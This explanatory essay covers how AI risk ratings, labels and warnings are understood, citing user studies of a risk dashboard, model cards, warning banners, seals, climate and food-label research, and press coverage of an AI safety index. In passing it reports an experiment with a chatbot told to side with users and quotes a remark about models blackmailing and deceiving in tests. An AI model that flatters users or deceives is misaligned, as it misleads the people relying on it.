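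Hauschke and Hildebrandt's label grades transparency, not risk. They call the description "independent of the risk posed by the product", and they set no minimum grade, although a regulator or buyer could. A dangerous chatbot could earn an A for transparency if its maker documented and explained it well. People who know energy labels may not expect this, because the letter on a fridge measures electricity use, which is what the buyer wants to know. A parent could easily take an A on a chatbot to mean "safe".

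### What 21 readers said about a dashboard

The Systemic Risk Index shows a letter and a number for each company and risk, and readers can open a row to see the tests behind it. To find out how well this works, Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. The participants were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit. These are six of the statements, slightly shortened:

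| Statement | Rated it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 of 21 |
| It is clear whether a higher score is better or worse | 20 of 21 |
| I can easily find the source, method and limitations behind a score | 15 of 21 |
| I can distinguish missing measurements from poor performance | 12 of 21 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score is not enough to call an organisation "safe" | 12 of 21 |
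| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 of 21 |

At least ten people must have agreed with the first statement but not the last. They probably understood the score less well than they thought, because knowing what a score means includes knowing what it doesn't cover. Someone who confidently reads Anthropic's B+ as a verdict on whether Claude is good for children has misunderstood it.

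There is also some reason to doubt the answers about direction, which nearly everyone in the study said was clear. One row covers a multiple-choice test of knowledge about weapons. According to the description beside it, "a high score is the worrying one", but OpenAI's score of 4.9 out of 100 appears with an F-. Readers could therefore find 4.9 reassuring because of the description or alarming because of the F-. The test doesn't count towards the grade.

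Emmerson and colleagues are open about the fact that they measured only what people said they understood. They had no comparison group with a simpler format, and with 21 people, the true share who would claim to understand the limits could be anywhere from about a quarter to 70%. A better test would have right and wrong answers. For example, the researchers could ask whether a C+ for xAI shows that its chatbot protects users' privacy. (It doesn't, because privacy isn't one of the four risks.)

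### A card against a full report

Bogucka and colleagues designed a one-page card that gives an AI system's legal risk level under the AI Act, its benefits, its risks and safeguards, the data it uses and where to complain. They then gave people a task to test the card against a longer report containing the same kinds of information.

The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each read the card for one of two imaginary supermarket systems and the report for the other. The systems were a checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. After each document, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which format the writer had read, scored the emails from 1 to 5.

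| Group | Email score, report | Email score, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |

A full point on a five-point scale is a large improvement, and all three groups also worked faster. Among the public, 70% preferred the card. But some participants found it lacked enough detail for a serious decision, and one complained that a filled-in box without an explanation "was not useful".

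The scores measure how well people used the information, which is related to understanding it but isn't the same. The best emails were specific, took a clear position and mentioned a range of risks, benefits and safeguards. The card lists those points in short phrases, so a writer could copy several of them into an email without understanding how they fit together. A well-argued email in favour of a badly designed system would also score highly. The study is good evidence for giving people a card before a report, but it doesn't show that the card leads to better decisions.

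### Warnings that change trust

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to testing decisions. Both tested whether written information about an AI system's risks changes how people see or use it, though neither used a rating.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied 500 American adults who might ask a chatbot about their health. One group of 116 saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example conversation. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.13 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI in general.

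The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, but confidence was slightly lower with the cards (3.85, against 3.97), a difference small enough to be chance. People who knew more about AI seemed to gain confidence, though this comes from an exploratory analysis with many comparisons. The cards also made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but had no clear effect on that choice for emotional companionship, which is discouraging for raters who want to warn lonely users about companion apps.

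A parent who reads "High Risk" may likewise trust a product less without knowing which uses to avoid.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to warnings. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some participants saw no label. Others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships.

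The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, but didn't reliably change how sure they were of being in the right or whether they intended to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection".

The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The strongest warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The range of uncertainty for the second extends to 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. The safest reading is that a warning banner does very little, though it may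 slightly affect people's judgement.

### Seals and the people who issue them

Readers of a positive label, such as a seal, may respond to the name on it rather than to what it certifies. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't affect trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants wanted verification most, even though seals about it were the ones they understood least.

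Other results are more favourable to labels because they show higher trust, though this is a benefit only if the product deserves it. Zhou and colleagues report that *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) found that labels increased trust and people's intention to use a product. They also describe an experiment in which certification raised trust before people had used a system and made them less vigilant.

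Wording can also affect how readers see an AI system. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for car AI that used one word or the other. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change their judgements of specific driving scenarios, but it did make them more likely to credit the AI with human qualities such as benevolence, so raters should probably avoid the word.

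In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners labels for AI models that were modelled on appliance energy labels. One compared the experience to looking for a washing machine and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The practitioners liked the simplicity but sometimes misunderstood the labels, even though all but one had practical experience with AI. A parent without that experience would presumably find the labels harder to understand.

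### Evidence from climate reports and food labels

Older research on risk communication provides some of the missing evidence. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the reports of the UN's climate panel, which uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. Readers gave estimates much closer to 50%, even when they had the panel's definitions available. A later study in 24 countries found the same pattern, and showed that printing the numbers beside the words helped readers interpret them.

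This finding applies well to likelihood words such as "unlikely" and "occasional". Raters who use these words should print the numerical range each time, although some, such as Common Sense Media, would first have to choose a range. The finding is less useful for "High Risk", which combines likelihood with severity and doesn't correspond to a single number.

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how admitting uncertainty affects readers' trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Adding a numerical range to a fact, such as an unemployment figure, reduced trust only slightly. A vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. The facts tested were mostly official statistics with fairly narrow ranges. A little-known rater who reports that a failure rate is between 7% and 29% may lose more trust, but nobody seems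 to have tested this.

Graded food labels can help people compare products, but laboratory studies can overstate their effect on purchases. In 2018, Manon Egnell and colleagues asked about 12,000 people in 12 countries to rank foods by nutritional quality using one of five labels. Nutri-Score, a coloured letter from A to E, helped the most. But when Pierre Dubois and colleagues tested labels in 60 French supermarkets, the effects on purchases were on average about 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. The AI studies described here were online experiments, surveys or interviews, so the effects they found may also be smaller in practice.

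Food is also easier to rate than AI. Shoppers usually compare products of the same kind, recipes seldom change, and a laboratory can measure the salt. A chatbot can change overnight, and laboratory tests can't measure the risk that a pupil will become dependent on it. Even appliance labels need updating. In 2021 the EU began returning to a plain scale from A to G because so many products had reached classes such as A+++.

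### One rating in the press

Many people will learn about a rating from a news story, which may leave out its qualifications. The Future of Life Institute describes its July 2026 index as an evaluation of companies' "safety practices", and wants it to put reputational pressure on them. But the title is *AI Safety Index*, and a reader who sees a C+ under that title could easily take it as a grade for Claude rather than for Anthropic's practices.

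The Axios story focused on company conduct. Its headline was about safety pledges, and it explained that the grades came largely from public policies, research and company disclosures. It mentioned that the institute campaigns on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns, but did not state that the grades don't measure product safety. It also quoted one reviewer, Stuart Russell, on AI systems "blackmailing, deceiving, launching nuclear weapons in tests". Russell made the remark at a UN conference and was talking about how models behave, but a hurried reader could take it as the reason for the grades.

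eWeek made the distinction explicit. Its writers called the index "more useful as a vendor-governance benchmark than a product ranking", gave the date on which the institute stopped collecting evidence, and advised buyers to ask for current test results.

Mistral relied on the same distinction in the Axios story when it objected that the index penalises open models, because customers decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. A careful customer's product built on a model from a company with an F could be safer than a careless customer's product built on a model from the top-rated company. This doesn't excuse Mistral's own practices, which are what the institute graded.

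Two stories can't represent the press as a whole. Both reported the overall grades accurately, and the difference between them was a couple of sentences.

### A technical result rewritten for the public

The district's test of the homework chatbot can serve as an example. A technical summary might read: "v3.2, pupil account, defaults. Indirect self-harm disclosure: 8/50 fail (16%, 95% CI 7–29%). Severity significant, likelihood occasional. Overall: High." A public version could be:

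> We rate version 3.2 of the homework chatbot, on a pupil's account with default settings, as High risk. The main reason is that it can miss a pupil who hints at self-harm. We sent it 50 messages with such hints, and 8 of its replies did not point to help. This was one small test, so the evidence is limited and the true failure rate could be anywhere from 7 to 29 in every 100 hints. We made this rating on 13 November 2026. It expires on 13 May 2027, or earlier if the version or default settings change. It does not cover voice, images or long conversations, or whether pupils become dependent on the chatbot.

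The statement leaves out "significant" and "occasional" because a parent can't guess their special meanings in the risk matrix. It uses counts because, as Bogucka and colleagues note, people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". It also specifies that the 8 failures are out of 50 hints, since a parent might otherwise think the chatbot fails 16% of all pupils. If there were room for another sentence, it should say that one of the two raters would have chosen "Unacceptable".

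Nobody has tested this statement. The district could show it to half of a group of parents and only the words "High risk" to the other half, then ask everyone whether the rating covers long conversations and whether it will still apply in a year. Testing how the rating affects people's choices would take more work. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for AI products, varied the number of low-quality products and how much sellers had to disclose, and compared people's choices with those of an ideal statistical reasoner. A similar experiment could show whether a rating steers people away from bad products or makes them nervous about all AI products.

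### One grade or several

The best argument for a single grade is that people will use it. A practitioner told Fischer and colleagues that the label "helps me to land on a decision immediately", and a school has to decide yes or no. The Systemic Risk Index, by contrast, shows 225 letter grades when every row is open, far more than most parents would read.

Several grades can be more useful than one because readers care about different things. An English teacher may worry mainly that an AI system will write students' essays for them, while a school counsellor may worry that it will miss hints that a student is in distress. Neither can judge the risk they care about from the Future of Life Institute's overall C+ for Anthropic.

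One level can work for a single product if it is based on the worst serious harm and the label names that harm, as in "High risk: can miss hints of self-harm". An average isn't based on any one harm that the label could name. Several grades are better for a company because its openness and test results have little to do with each other. VDE's choice to use only five seems right.

Publishing both an overall grade and domain grades may not be enough, because the overall grade gets more coverage. eWeek's headline was about the C+, and Axios named existential safety as the weakest area but printed only overall grades. If the institute dropped its overall grade, some journalists would calculate an average themselves, but others would have to pick a domain and name it.
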